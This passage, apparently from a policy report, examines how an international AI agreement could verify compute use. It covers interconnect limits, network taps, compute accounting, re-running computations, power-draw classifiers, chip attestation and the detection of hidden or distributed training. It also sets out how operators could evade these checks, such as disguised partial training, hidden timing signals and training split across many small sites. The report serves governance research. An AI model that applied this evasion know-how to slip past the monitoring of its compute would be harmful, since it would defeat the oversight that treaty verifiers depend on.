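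Evidence for the other factor in the 10,000-fold allowance comes from CocktailSGD, a method that compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the result, though it was tested on adapting existing models rather than training new ones. Multiplying the two reductions assumes that they work together, and at a scale hundreds of times larger than in the DiLoCo experiments. Scher and Thiergart call the figure rough. It seems to overestimate what a cheater could have done in 2024, which is sensible when setting a limit.

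Streaming DiLoCo, an improved 2025 version from the same research group, exchanges the weights in portions instead of all at once, which makes the bursts smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention it but tested only the basic method, whose large bursts set off their alarm. Better methods would also make it easier to train between data centres over the internet, where no inspector had installed a limit.

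Memory is a further obstacle for DiLoCo, because each pod has to hold a complete copy of the model. Training also takes about six to ten times as much memory as inference, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, in which the company Lucid Computing proposes a more elaborate limit. The company would make each pod just large enough to run today's biggest models, so a pod would have only a small fraction of the memory needed to train a model ten times larger. The design also includes a router that sends users' requests to pods at random, so that pods can't easily pass work to each other.

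Lucid Computing estimates that these measures would slow the training of a model with 60 trillion weights by a factor of at least 350, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000. It used an AI model to produce the estimates and has not yet built or tested the system.

Lucid's proposed cap is 1 gigabit a second (125 MB/s) for a pod of 72 chips, a thousand times higher than Scher and Thiergart's. This leaves room for requests that contain many images, but it would do little to stop the training of smaller models. On Scher and Thiergart's figures, low-communication training of a 405-billion-weight model needs 13.1 MB/s for each pod, or perhaps 75 MB/s on these faster chips. Both rates are below Lucid's cap, so the cap by itself would not slow the run. The company accepts that its guarantee is weaker for models below the current frontier. The design might help stop the frontier from advancing, but it would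 be a poor way to enforce a threshold of 10^26 operations, which a 405-billion-weight model could reach if it trained on enough text.

### Reinforcement learning and partial training

All these calculations assume that an operator wants to train every weight of a new model from scratch. Reinforcement learning is different because much of it consists of generating attempts, which a pod can do at full speed under an interconnect limit. Scher and Thiergart warn that if generating data came to take up most of the compute used in training, these limits might not slow training much.

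Even then, the pods that generate attempts need updated weights from time to time. How much a limit slows the process would depend largely on how often operators may load a new model. With one load every 48 hours, a pod could receive 45 updates in 90 days, but developers normally update much more often. A limit would therefore probably slow reinforcement learning on a large model, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin left the question for later work.

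Training only a small share of the weights is a more serious problem. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, often less than 1% of the total, so the gradients shrink in proportion. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 1% of 13.1 MB/s is 131 KB/s, almost exactly their limit. In theory, the hundredfold slow-down would disappear if the other savings worked equally well on the smaller set of weights.

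However, LoRA normally adapts a model that already exists, and it is unclear whether anything similar could train a frontier model from scratch. Many adaptations are also small enough to run inside one pod, where a limit between pods has no effect. In 90 days, 128 H100s can perform about 4 × 10^23 operations, or 1/250 of the 10^26 threshold. That is very little compute for training a frontier model, but it could be plenty for changing an existing model's behaviour. Interconnect limits are therefore much better suited to preventing new frontier models than to preventing improvements to existing ones.

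The size of the pod matters as much as the speed of its outside links. Google's pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, and Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that an entire frontier training run could fit inside one. Huawei's planned pods raise the same problem. An agreement would have to set a maximum pod size and make some operators divide their machines. They would resist this because large pods also make inference more efficient. Huawei would probably lose more than NVIDIA because it depends more on large pods.

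### Reading the traffic

A network tap gives a verifier evidence about the content and volume of the data. The simplest tap for optical fibre is a passive one, a glass splitter that diverts some of the light into a second fibre while the rest continues. An active tap receives the data, processes them and sends them on, which adds a small delay but lets the device alter the signal.

In Cankaya's scheme, the tap calculates a hash of each portion of traffic, a short fingerprint that would change if the data changed, and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secured computer, which checks the data against the declaration, partly by re-running some of the work. If the operator has altered or deleted the data, it can't produce a match.

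What a tap can reveal depends on where it is.

| Position of the tap | What the traffic includes | Cost, as a share of the data centre | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections to the outside world | Users' requests, staff commands, the model's answers | Under 0.01% | Hidden signals |
| Links to storage | Models and data loaded, copies saved during training | About 0.3% to 0.5% | Splitters may leave too little light |
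| Optical links between chips | Gradients and other intermediate results | About 0.2% to 1.5% | Too much data to record in full |
| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges between neighbouring chips | No firm estimate | Needs the manufacturer's help and at least a year |

The measure in the first row is cheap because little data leaves the building. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100s or similar chips could generate 385,000 tokens a second. Each token currently travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, so the total is 0.77 gigabits a second, well within the capacity of one inexpensive network card. A site with 200,000 chips would send about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the actual traffic were a hundred times higher, the equipment would cost about $885,000, compared with roughly $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

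Those wrappers also make each answer more than a hundred times larger than in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, so an operator subject to their interconnect limit would have to add the wrappers outside the pod.

Stock exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, has installed dozens of taps that record the exact time of trading messages. The taps use field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits engineers can configure for one simple task. These chips are much easier to inspect than an ordinary computer. But the exchange's equipment does not have to withstand attack by a foreign government.

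An operator would worry that a foreign tap was leaking its secrets, and a verifier would not trust a tap that the operator had made. Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on the tap's output so that the operator can see every bit that goes to the verifier, recalculate the hashes, and confirm that nothing else is leaving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a design that covers every wire between a cluster and the outside world. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), gives a schematic design of the device and estimates the storage it would need.

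Hidden signals are harder to rule out. An operator could in principle send information through details that a hash of the main content does not cover, such as the timing of messages. Cankaya roughly estimates that 100 bits a second could get past a well-designed tap at the edge of the data centre. That is one ten-thousandth of the 1-megabit limit and too slow for exchanging gradients, but it might be enough for instructions and short answers. Cankaya considers this the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are sufficient by themselves.

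An active tap could remove many of these signals by rewriting the address information and evening out the timing. Researchers at Rice University built such a device, NetWarden, on a programmable switch. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made, according to Cankaya's working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that two firms have built prototype taps for AI clusters. Ulyssean, a start-up founded in 2025, built its prototype that year, and Amodo built one in 2026. Ulyssean makes hardware and software for AI data centres, according to its investor Entrepreneur First. Amodo is now studying whether splitters leave enough light for the very fast links in AI clusters. The answer will largely determine whether verifiers can tap the inner networks soon and at a reasonable cost, or have to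 rely on monitoring at the edge.

Capturing the data is probably easier than analyzing it. Baker and colleagues list the analysis as an open research challenge, because a verifier would have to show from the traffic between chips that a cluster had run only the declared work. A mismatch between the traffic and the declared work would not prove cheating, since a hardware fault or software error could cause one. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, or operators could dismiss every one as a malfunction.

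### What each method asks of an operator

A limit is easier for an operator to accept because the verifier learns little beyond how much data crosses a pod's boundary, and needs no access to weights, code or users' questions. But this also means the verifier can't tell one model from another. A limit could therefore help enforce a halt or a threshold, but not a rule that a model must pass certain tests before deployment. Taps could in principle support all of these rules, because the recorded data can show which model produced an answer.

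Limits are also simpler to build than a monitoring system that uses taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin think a company's engineers could install a software version in a few weeks. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure hardware version to take less than two years and to need only small changes to existing equipment. Taps at the edge of a data centre use available parts too, but the full system also includes a secured computer to check the data and a way to repeat calculations exactly, and the operator has to store large amounts of traffic. Because limits are simpler to build, Lucid Computing presents its limit as a first phase, with taps and re-running calculations to follow.

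The equipment is cheap, but the limit would restrict how operators could use their chips. Under Lucid's design, a pod could only run inference. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, a computer outside the pod would have to do it and send back the result as a new request. Lucid thinks this would require only modest changes to ordinary services but would disrupt research much more. Any permitted training would need a separate cluster without the limit, and inspectors would have to monitor that cluster in some other way.

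Both methods depend on guarding the building, because a limit or a tap is useless if data can leave by another route. Inspectors would have to check the cabling, look inside servers for undeclared network parts, and rule out wireless links. Scher and Thiergart suggest using metal enclosures to block radio signals. Neither method applies to a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

The most practical arrangement would probably combine limits on pods that only do inference with taps on the site's outside connections. The taps would add less than 0.01% to the site's cost and would start building a record that verifiers could examine once methods for analysing it were ready.

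### Factory or data centre?

A fixed set would apply the control in the factory, where the chips are linked together. This would be hard to undo, but it would not affect the 20 million accelerators that already exist. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for more secure chips to be developed and make up enough of the stock. Controlling the manufacture of network equipment looks even less promising, because many companies make it and ordinary data centres use it widely.

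The data centre is therefore the better control point, because the limit depends on how the operator has connected the equipment. Inspectors would still need to confirm that nobody had tampered with the limiting devices before delivery. Lucid suggests that each side could supply its own device and connect the two in series, so that traffic has to pass through both. Neither side would then have to trust the other's factories. The control would also not depend on one country's hold over a supplier, and American and Chinese inspectors could apply it to each other's data centres on equal terms.

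The weakness of this approach is that a government could reverse it quickly. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that breaking such an agreement would be very easy, and compare the risk to the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal. If the fast cables and switches were still in the building, technicians could probably reconnect a cluster within days. An agreement could lengthen that time by requiring operators to remove the spare network equipment and store it elsewhere under joint seal. Switches and transceivers are in short supply, so a government that broke the agreement could not easily buy replacements.

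A state that reconnects its cluster still needs time to train a model. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 90 days on 32,000 H100s and about nine days on 320,000. Other governments would have that long to respond if they learned at once, from cameras or alarms, that the limit had been removed. The warning time therefore depends less on the network equipment than on how many chips the agreement lets a state keep in one place.

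## Checking what declared chips are computing

An agreement that allows a cluster to train models cannot limit the cluster's interconnect, so a verifier has to check its work another way. The operator first declares what it ran, including the code, the data, the resulting models and the time each job took. The verifier then has to establish that these jobs happened and that any computing they don't account for is too little for a forbidden job.

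### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting checks whether an operator's unexplained chip-hours could support a violation. To find the unexplained chip-hours, the verifier multiplies the number of chips by the hours in a period and subtracts the chip-hours that the operator can prove it used as declared.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the operator can account for 186 million, the remaining 30 million are less than half of the 69 million that a training run of 10^26 operations needs. If it can account for only 140 million, the remaining 76 million would be enough. The verifier also has to add up unexplained hours across periods, because 30 million every 90 days would be enough for a full run within seven months.

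Accounting has to become more precise as the number of chips grows. A run of 10^26 operations uses 32% of the chip-hours at this site, but only about 3% of the chip-hours that a million H100s provide.

Proving how long a job took is harder than proving that it happened. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier estimate how fast an efficient cluster would finish each declared job and look for jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, but they list this among the unsolved research problems. One difficulty is that efficiency varies even in honest training; Meta's ranged from 38% to 43% for Llama 3. An operator that reached 43% but reported 38% would free about 12% of its chip-hours. At the 100,000-chip site, that would be too little for a 10^26 run in 90 days, but a million-chip operator could free enough for three such runs in that time.

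### Repeating part of the work

The verifier can confirm that a declared training run took place by repeating part of it on a machine it trusts. Shavit described this method in the 2023 paper that also proposed a chip register. During training, each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights in its memory, and the operator keeps snapshots of the weights, along with the data and code. Inspectors later read the hashes from a sample of chips, and the operator has to show which declared run each hash came from. The verifier then picks a few stretches of training at random, reruns each one from its starting snapshot, and checks that the result matches the next snapshot.

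A verifier can catch a large violation with few of these checks. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site hid a 10^26 run and covered the missing hours with invented jobs. About a third of its declared work would be false, so checking eight random stretches would give the verifier a 95% chance of including a false one. At a site with a million chips, the same run would be a smaller share of the declared work, and the verifier would need about 90 checks. If each stretch took 6,900 chip-hours, or a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 run, those 90 checks would occupy about 290 H100s for 90 days.

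Shorter stretches of training take less computing to repeat but require more snapshots. For a model with 405 billion weights, 10,000 snapshots would fill about 8 million gigabytes, and the other data needed to resume training would add to that.

These figures assume that rerunning a falsified stretch of training always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to produce convincing records of training that it never did. Researchers have proposed extra tests for such forgeries, but no reliable set exists yet.

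Shavit's plan relies on every chip to record its hashes honestly. More recent designs collect evidence outside the chip, and Cankaya's uses network taps to record the hashes. Re-running now also covers inference. The verifier takes a recorded question and answer, runs the declared model on the question, and checks whether it could have produced the answer. Without this check, an operator could declare one model and serve a different one.

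Two runs of the same computation seldom match exactly, even when no one is cheating, because accelerators round their results and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. One common 16-bit format can represent only even numbers between 2,048 and 4,096. Adding 1 to 2,048 and then adding 1 again gives 2,048, because each result is rounded back down, but adding the two 1s first gives 2,050. A chip splits each long sum into many parts, and another chip model or software version may split it differently.

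In training, the differences can grow with every step, which is another reason to repeat only short stretches. In text generation, a tiny difference can change one word and with it the rest of the answer. To avoid this, the verifier can give the model the declared answer word by word and check at each point whether the next word was a likely choice.

The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, and a wide tolerance makes forgery easier. Engineers can make exact matching possible by writing software that fixes the order of every calculation, but such software usually runs more slowly, and the verifier would probably need the same model of chip as the operator.

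### A computer that both sides trust

Re-running a computation to check it exposes the AI company's weights, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. The company would not want to send them to a rival's computer, but the verifier could not rely on a result produced on the company's own computer.

Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and guards the machines and runs the tests, while the operator controls everything that leaves the room. The operator can block radio signals, search staff for storage devices, and restrict the output to a pass or a fail. At a few bits per test, stealing a file of several hundred gigabytes would take an impractically large number of tests.

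The chips inside the trusted cluster are a harder problem. If the verifier uses the same model of chip as the operator, and it was made in the operator's country, a hidden flaw could corrupt the check. The operator could instead adapt its code to run on the verifier's own chips, but the results would then match less closely. The verifier could also emulate the operator's chip in software, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computing as the original work.

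Both sides also have to agree on who or what examines the results. Automatic tests reveal the least, but their designers have to anticipate every kind of cheating. Human inspectors can follow up on something odd, though they learn more. An AI auditor could follow up too, and the operator could insist on wiping its memory afterward, but both governments would have to trust the AI.

Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose a similar arrangement that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have verified. A device with one simple job is much easier to inspect than an accelerator, and the complicated analysis can happen in one well-guarded place. Baker and colleagues credit the same group with a stricter safeguard, in which human inspectors would volunteer to stay in physical isolation.

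### Recognising training from a chip's power use

Re-running a computation checks only work that the operator has declared. To detect undeclared work on the same chips, a verifier could measure their electricity use with its own meter, since every calculation consumes energy.

Training also draws power in a distinctive pattern. In each step, the chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate the gradients, and then updates the weights. The update depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip's power use drops briefly. Inference involves only the forward pass.

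In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern with a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200, the successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, then trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and everything else. The probe took about ten million readings a second, but the classifier was still about 95% accurate with 1/256 as many readings, so cheaper equipment might be good enough.

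In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) replaced the probe with telemetry, nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already report, such as temperature, power and memory use. One reading a second was enough to recognise training on nine GPU types, from a laptop chip to the B200. Collecting the readings does not slow the chip down or reveal anything about the model. However, the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method works only if tamper-resistant hardware protects and signs them.

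Both of these classifiers learned from examples of training workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead gave a detector examples of only the declared work and had it flag anything else. When Kimpson hid short episodes of training among ordinary inference on an H200, the detector raised the alarm after a median of three seconds.

| Experiment | Main result | False alarms | Weakest result against disguised training |
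|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of traces classified correctly | Some of the 3% classified wrongly | 48% to 88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% of samples classified correctly | 3.06% of samples without training | 43% detected |
| Kimpson | All 188 hidden episodes detected, in 23.4 hours of recordings overall | One in 8.8 hours of declared work | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected |

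The weakest results in the first two experiments both involve disguised LoRA, a form of partial training that interconnect limits also handle badly, so combining the two methods would leave much the same gap. Kimpson did not test that disguise, so the 99.9% is not directly comparable. The extra rule in the first experiment looks for the brief drop in power during a weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp tuned it to cause no false alarms on their main recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had kept aside.

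The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari got their 43% result only after giving the evader full knowledge of an earlier version of the detector.

At an error rate of 3.06%, a verifier monitoring 100,000 chips that were all doing permitted inference would see about 3,000 false alarms at any moment. The verifier could wait for repeated alarms, but that helps less if the same permitted job keeps causing them. Kimpson's detector seems to raise far fewer false alarms, but the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The detector raised no alarms while the chip was generating text, but that period is too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour.

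Kimpson's approach also depends heavily on the reference, the recording of declared work that defines what is normal. If the reference leaves out a legitimate kind of work, the detector may sound the alarm almost constantly, so inspectors at least know something is wrong. But if the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the detector can accept training as normal. In one test, training in only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm level completely hid the hardest case. The detector still stayed quiet during declared work, as it should, so its behavior then would not have revealed the problem.

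Inspectors would have to watch the reference recording being made and later test the detector with known examples of training. They would also need recordings from several days, because a detector that used a single day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

A classifier from one laboratory may also fail in another. Kimpson tested two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, using recordings from the same model of chip. One missed a hidden training run entirely. The other caught it but classified all ordinary prompt-reading as training.

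### How much hidden work a meter can rule out

Even a perfect classifier would only show that a chip was training. To enforce a threshold, the verifier has to know how much computing took place, and a chip's total energy use is a poor measure of that.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on an A100. It ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some number formats need much more energy than others. Even within one 16-bit format, it varied by a factor of two depending on the numbers in the calculation. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

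They then calculated the largest amount of hidden work that a meter could not rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full rated speed in its declared format. The table also shows what each share would amount to for 100,000 H100s over 90 days, if the A100 results applied to them.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, besides the meter reading | Hidden work it cannot rule out | Operations at the 100,000-chip site |
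|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Also that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers in the test | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and unused | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^25 |

The first share is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work. These shares are upper limits that a real cheater might not reach. In a practical test, though, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising total energy use above what an honest operator might use.

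Only the last two rows would rule out a 10^26 run at this site, and both assume something about the hidden work that the verifier could not check. Re-running also helps much less if the verifier does not know how fast the operator's chip was running. The limit then stays at about 1. An antenna near the rack might detect the clock speed, but nobody has a method ready to deploy.

A meter is therefore useful mainly as a supplement to other evidence. It can reveal some large discrepancies, such as a supposedly idle chip running at full power. In these tests, an idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, while a busy one drew about 370.

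### From one chip to a data centre

Most of this evidence comes from single chips, and both probe experiments used an H200 at the same engineering firm, Amodo. Kimpson's detector monitored a model with only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari tested the largest systems, servers of up to eight chips. They detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training spread over several chips, but a frontier cluster has thousands of servers that size.

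A test on one chip cannot reproduce the strongest signal from a large cluster. During ordinary training, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange gradients, about once a second. Published measurements suggest that power use falls by about 30% in each pause. A single chip has no other chips to exchange gradients with, so the same rhythm changed power use by only a few watts on one A100.

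Single-chip tests also cannot show what happens when one meter covers many different jobs and the cooling system, or how much work an operator could hide by spreading it in small amounts over thousands of chips. Kimpson and colleagues did not give a limit on hidden work for a whole facility, because it would depend on how the operator divided the work.

A site's total power draw does little to help identify AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and an electricity company could not tell that load apart from those of other large customers. The rhythm of the power draw may be more revealing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks this rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research. The program needs a meter that takes at least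 two readings a second.

They had no recordings from a real data centre, so they tested the program on simulated ones. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1% of samples without a large training run. Only one of eight disguises worked well. Its strongest version hid training in up to 73% of the samples, but over a full day the program still caught 87% of runs disguised this way. The false-alarm rate over a day was about 0.1%.

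That disguise also made training less efficient, requiring 93% more computing to reach the same result in an experiment with a very small model. If that held for frontier models, a hidden run would need nearly twice as many chip-hours, and compute accounting would be more likely to reveal it.

The simulation leaves important questions open. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm, and data centres may have good reasons to install them, since these swings are a problem for the electricity grid. The verifier could then put a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some permitted work has a similar rhythm, and the program cannot distinguish a small permitted training job from a large forbidden one. The program also relies on chips working in step, so it might miss low-communication training, in which the pods do not have to pause at the same time.

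### Chips that sign their own records

The most direct evidence of what a chip computes comes from the chip itself. In on-chip attestation, the chip produces a signed certificate of, for example, which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an answer. As in a location check, the chip signs with a secret key that the operator should be unable to read or replace. Anyone with the matching public key can check the certificate.

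A signature is only as reliable as the software that requests it. Secure boot is therefore meant to ensure that the chip starts only with approved system software. That software could keep a complete log, so that the operator could not leave out a job it wanted to hide. The chip's manufacturer usually decides which software to approve, but an agreement could transfer that power to the verifier.

Many chips also offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except while an agreed program is using it. A verifier could then test a model without seeing its weights, and the operator would not see the test questions. NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

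Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough for a treaty. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' chips. Companies also have a commercial incentive to put speed and early release ahead of security. They usually cannot repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

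A rival government might also worry that the company that designed the chip and wrote its system software had not only kept a copy of the key but also built in a hidden way to forge certificates. China would have these doubts about an American chip, and the United States about a Huawei one. The verifier could ask for the full design, take apart a random sample of chips, and compare their circuits with it. But how to do this reliably is still a research problem, and chip companies would have to reveal many of their secrets.

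### Sealed processors beside the accelerator

A separate processor could also do the checking. In the best-known proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a secure processor would sit beside the accelerators in a sealed enclosure, read the data passing in and out, and compare it with the operator's declaration or an agreed rule.

Such a processor can be slow and simple, so both sides could inspect its whole design and agree on where to make it. They could also add some versions to existing servers. It would still have to resist tampering, and dedicated security chips have had serious flaws.

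Early FlexHEG proposals emphasised locking, while later ones put more weight on monitoring. A locked server blocks forbidden jobs, or stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Locking would prevent violations as well as detect them, and it would work even in a data centre that inspectors had never found. But whoever held the licence key could shut down another country's AI.

One remedy is to require several governments to approve any shutdown. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement in which a small, known group of the operator's own chips issues the licences and the verifier watches the requests. The verifier would learn how many machines were running but could not turn them off.

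Little money has gone into this work compared with the cost of AI data centres. A charitable fund gave $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and another funder announced between $2 million and $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms in 2025.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that declared work was reported accurately, that it follows the rules, that known clusters did nothing else, and that no large clusters are hidden. They describe six layers, each a set of methods that could in principle complete all four tasks.

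| Layer | Main evidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of each job | Some are already in use, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Simpler versions could fit existing clusters; the analysis is unsolved |
| Analogue sensors | Power readings, combined with re-running | Could fit existing clusters; accounting methods and trusted clusters still need work |
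| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Nearly ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistent or revealing answers | Nearly ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Spying and intercepted communications | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

Adding layers helps because a cheater who evades one still has to get past the others. If three layers each had a 70% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it about 97% of the time.

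In practice, some failures would be related. Taps and sensors would both send their evidence to a trusted cluster, so a flaw in that cluster would weaken both layers. The layers that rely on staff are more independent, and they also protect the technical ones, because tampering with a chip or a meter usually takes several people, any of whom might report it.

Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they found but gave no date by which the technical layers would be ready. They expect those layers to remain open to evasion until researchers have solved the main problems and outside experts have tried to defeat the solutions. In early 2025, they found that most of these problems were receiving little or no attention, though the power experiments of 2026 have begun to address one of them.

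The trusted cluster is probably the best missing piece to build first, because both the taps and the sensors depend on it. It can also use existing chips, and a few hundred of those chips might be enough to check a very large operator.

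## Computing that would escape the controls

Network taps and power meters are useful only on equipment the verifier knows about. A government could cheat by keeping a data centre secret, or by dividing a training run among sites too small for anyone to register. As training methods improve, a developer might also reach a forbidden capability on a cluster that the rules allow.

### Finding a hidden data centre

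Other governments can look for a large data centre without the host's permission. Commercial satellites can show objects less than a metre across, which is enough to identify specialised cooling units. Infrared sensors can detect the heat from the chips, and Wasil and colleagues consider this method particularly promising because heat is hard to mask. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections.

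A government could roughly estimate how much computing a site can do from its electricity data, which it might get by agreement or by spying. Customs records might show more accelerators entering a region than its declared data centres could use. Banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware, as they now flag suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme, and to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

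Staff, contractors and neighbours may also notice a secret site. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. Baker and colleagues rely more on people than on satellite images, which they treat only as a supplement to their six layers.

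Larger data centres are harder to hide. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre because it uses too much power and space, but a site with only 16 H100s would not show up in heat or electricity data. Detection probably becomes doubtful at around 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because that load does not stand out among an electricity company's large customers. A hidden site of this size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. If 1% of the world's accelerators escaped the register, they would fill about 20 such sites.

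Intelligence agencies can surely locate more than the 15% of accelerators that Epoch AI found from public sources, but they would be looking for sites that a government had tried to hide.

### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than depend on finding secret data centres, because an accelerator can disappear at only a few stages of the supply chain, while a hidden building could be anywhere. Low-communication training also lets several data centres share one training run, so it may be hard to infer the size of the run from the size of any one building. They still recommend monitoring data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

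Rahman's confidence about frontier-scale sites is largely consistent with this, because Scher and Thiergart are worried about smaller sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 5 megawatts, and six or seven such sites would match the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier example. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

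Intelligence and satellite searches are most useful for finding chips that tracking misses, such as those made before the count began or in a secret factory.

### Training over the internet

Every register needs a cut-off, or inspectors would have to visit every university laboratory. The draft treaty on superintelligence sets a very low one, requiring registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier example. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated what a well-funded developer could do with sites just below the registration cut-off.

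In the simulation, the sites communicate over an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. Links inside a modern data centre are about 4,000 times faster. The sites train for up to 740 days with a form of DiLoCo, the low-communication method. A longer run would be pointless, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. At today's rate of progress, that limit would be about four and a half months, but Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow progress enough to extend it to two years.

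Scattering the chips wastes some of their work. The simulation multiplies three separate losses:

efficiency = (effect of infrequent exchanges) × (effect of compression) × (effect of averaging many copies).

Infrequent exchanges waste 2% to 10% of the computing, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging usually wastes the most, about 10% with few sites, but it can waste 85% with hundreds.

| Operations in the run | Sites | Chips, in H100-equivalents | Chip time, compared with one cluster | Operations one cluster would need for an equally good model | Cost of hardware |
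|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 | 1.3 times | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 34 | 540 | 2.7 times | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | 9,900 | 6.6 times | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,000 | About 38 times | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

The 38 follows from the figures in Rahman's paper if the run lasts the full 740 days, though the paper does not state it. At that scale each copy of the model has to span two sites, and the chips probably spend most of their time waiting for data. The fifth column allows for the diminishing returns from training a small model on more and more text. The model has to stay small because each site has little memory.

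These results are much worse for a threshold of 10^24 operations than for one of 10^26. A developer could exceed the draft treaty's limit with 32 chips in two small rooms, though it would take nearly two years. If those chips were missing from a register of every accelerator in the world, inspectors would need about 1.9 million random checks for a 95% chance of noticing. For the 75,000 chips in the last row, they would need only about 800, and the developer would also have to equip and maintain 4,706 sites without anyone revealing them.

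Nobody has yet trained a model this way at close to that scale. According to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo produced Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72.7 billion weights. Its developers trained it over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half the draft treaty's limit and 1/200 of 10^26. Still, the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. In an April 2026 review of the field, Ansari cites decentralised models of up to 10 billion weights and warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if the method keeps improving.

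The simulation's assumptions come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion weights. Rahman extrapolates from them to as many as 250 times more copies, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty above 10^26 operations. The simulation also generously assumes that the developer never runs out of good training text. The figures for 10^24 and 10^25 operations require much less extrapolation and are probably more reliable.

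Slower internet connections would make evasion far more expensive. At 10 megabits a second, the hardware for a run of 10^25 operations would cost $2.8 billion instead of $31 million. But this would mean slowing everyone's connection well below what American and Chinese households have now, and Rahman rejects the idea. Monitoring internet traffic would be even less useful, with very low effectiveness against both private groups and states.

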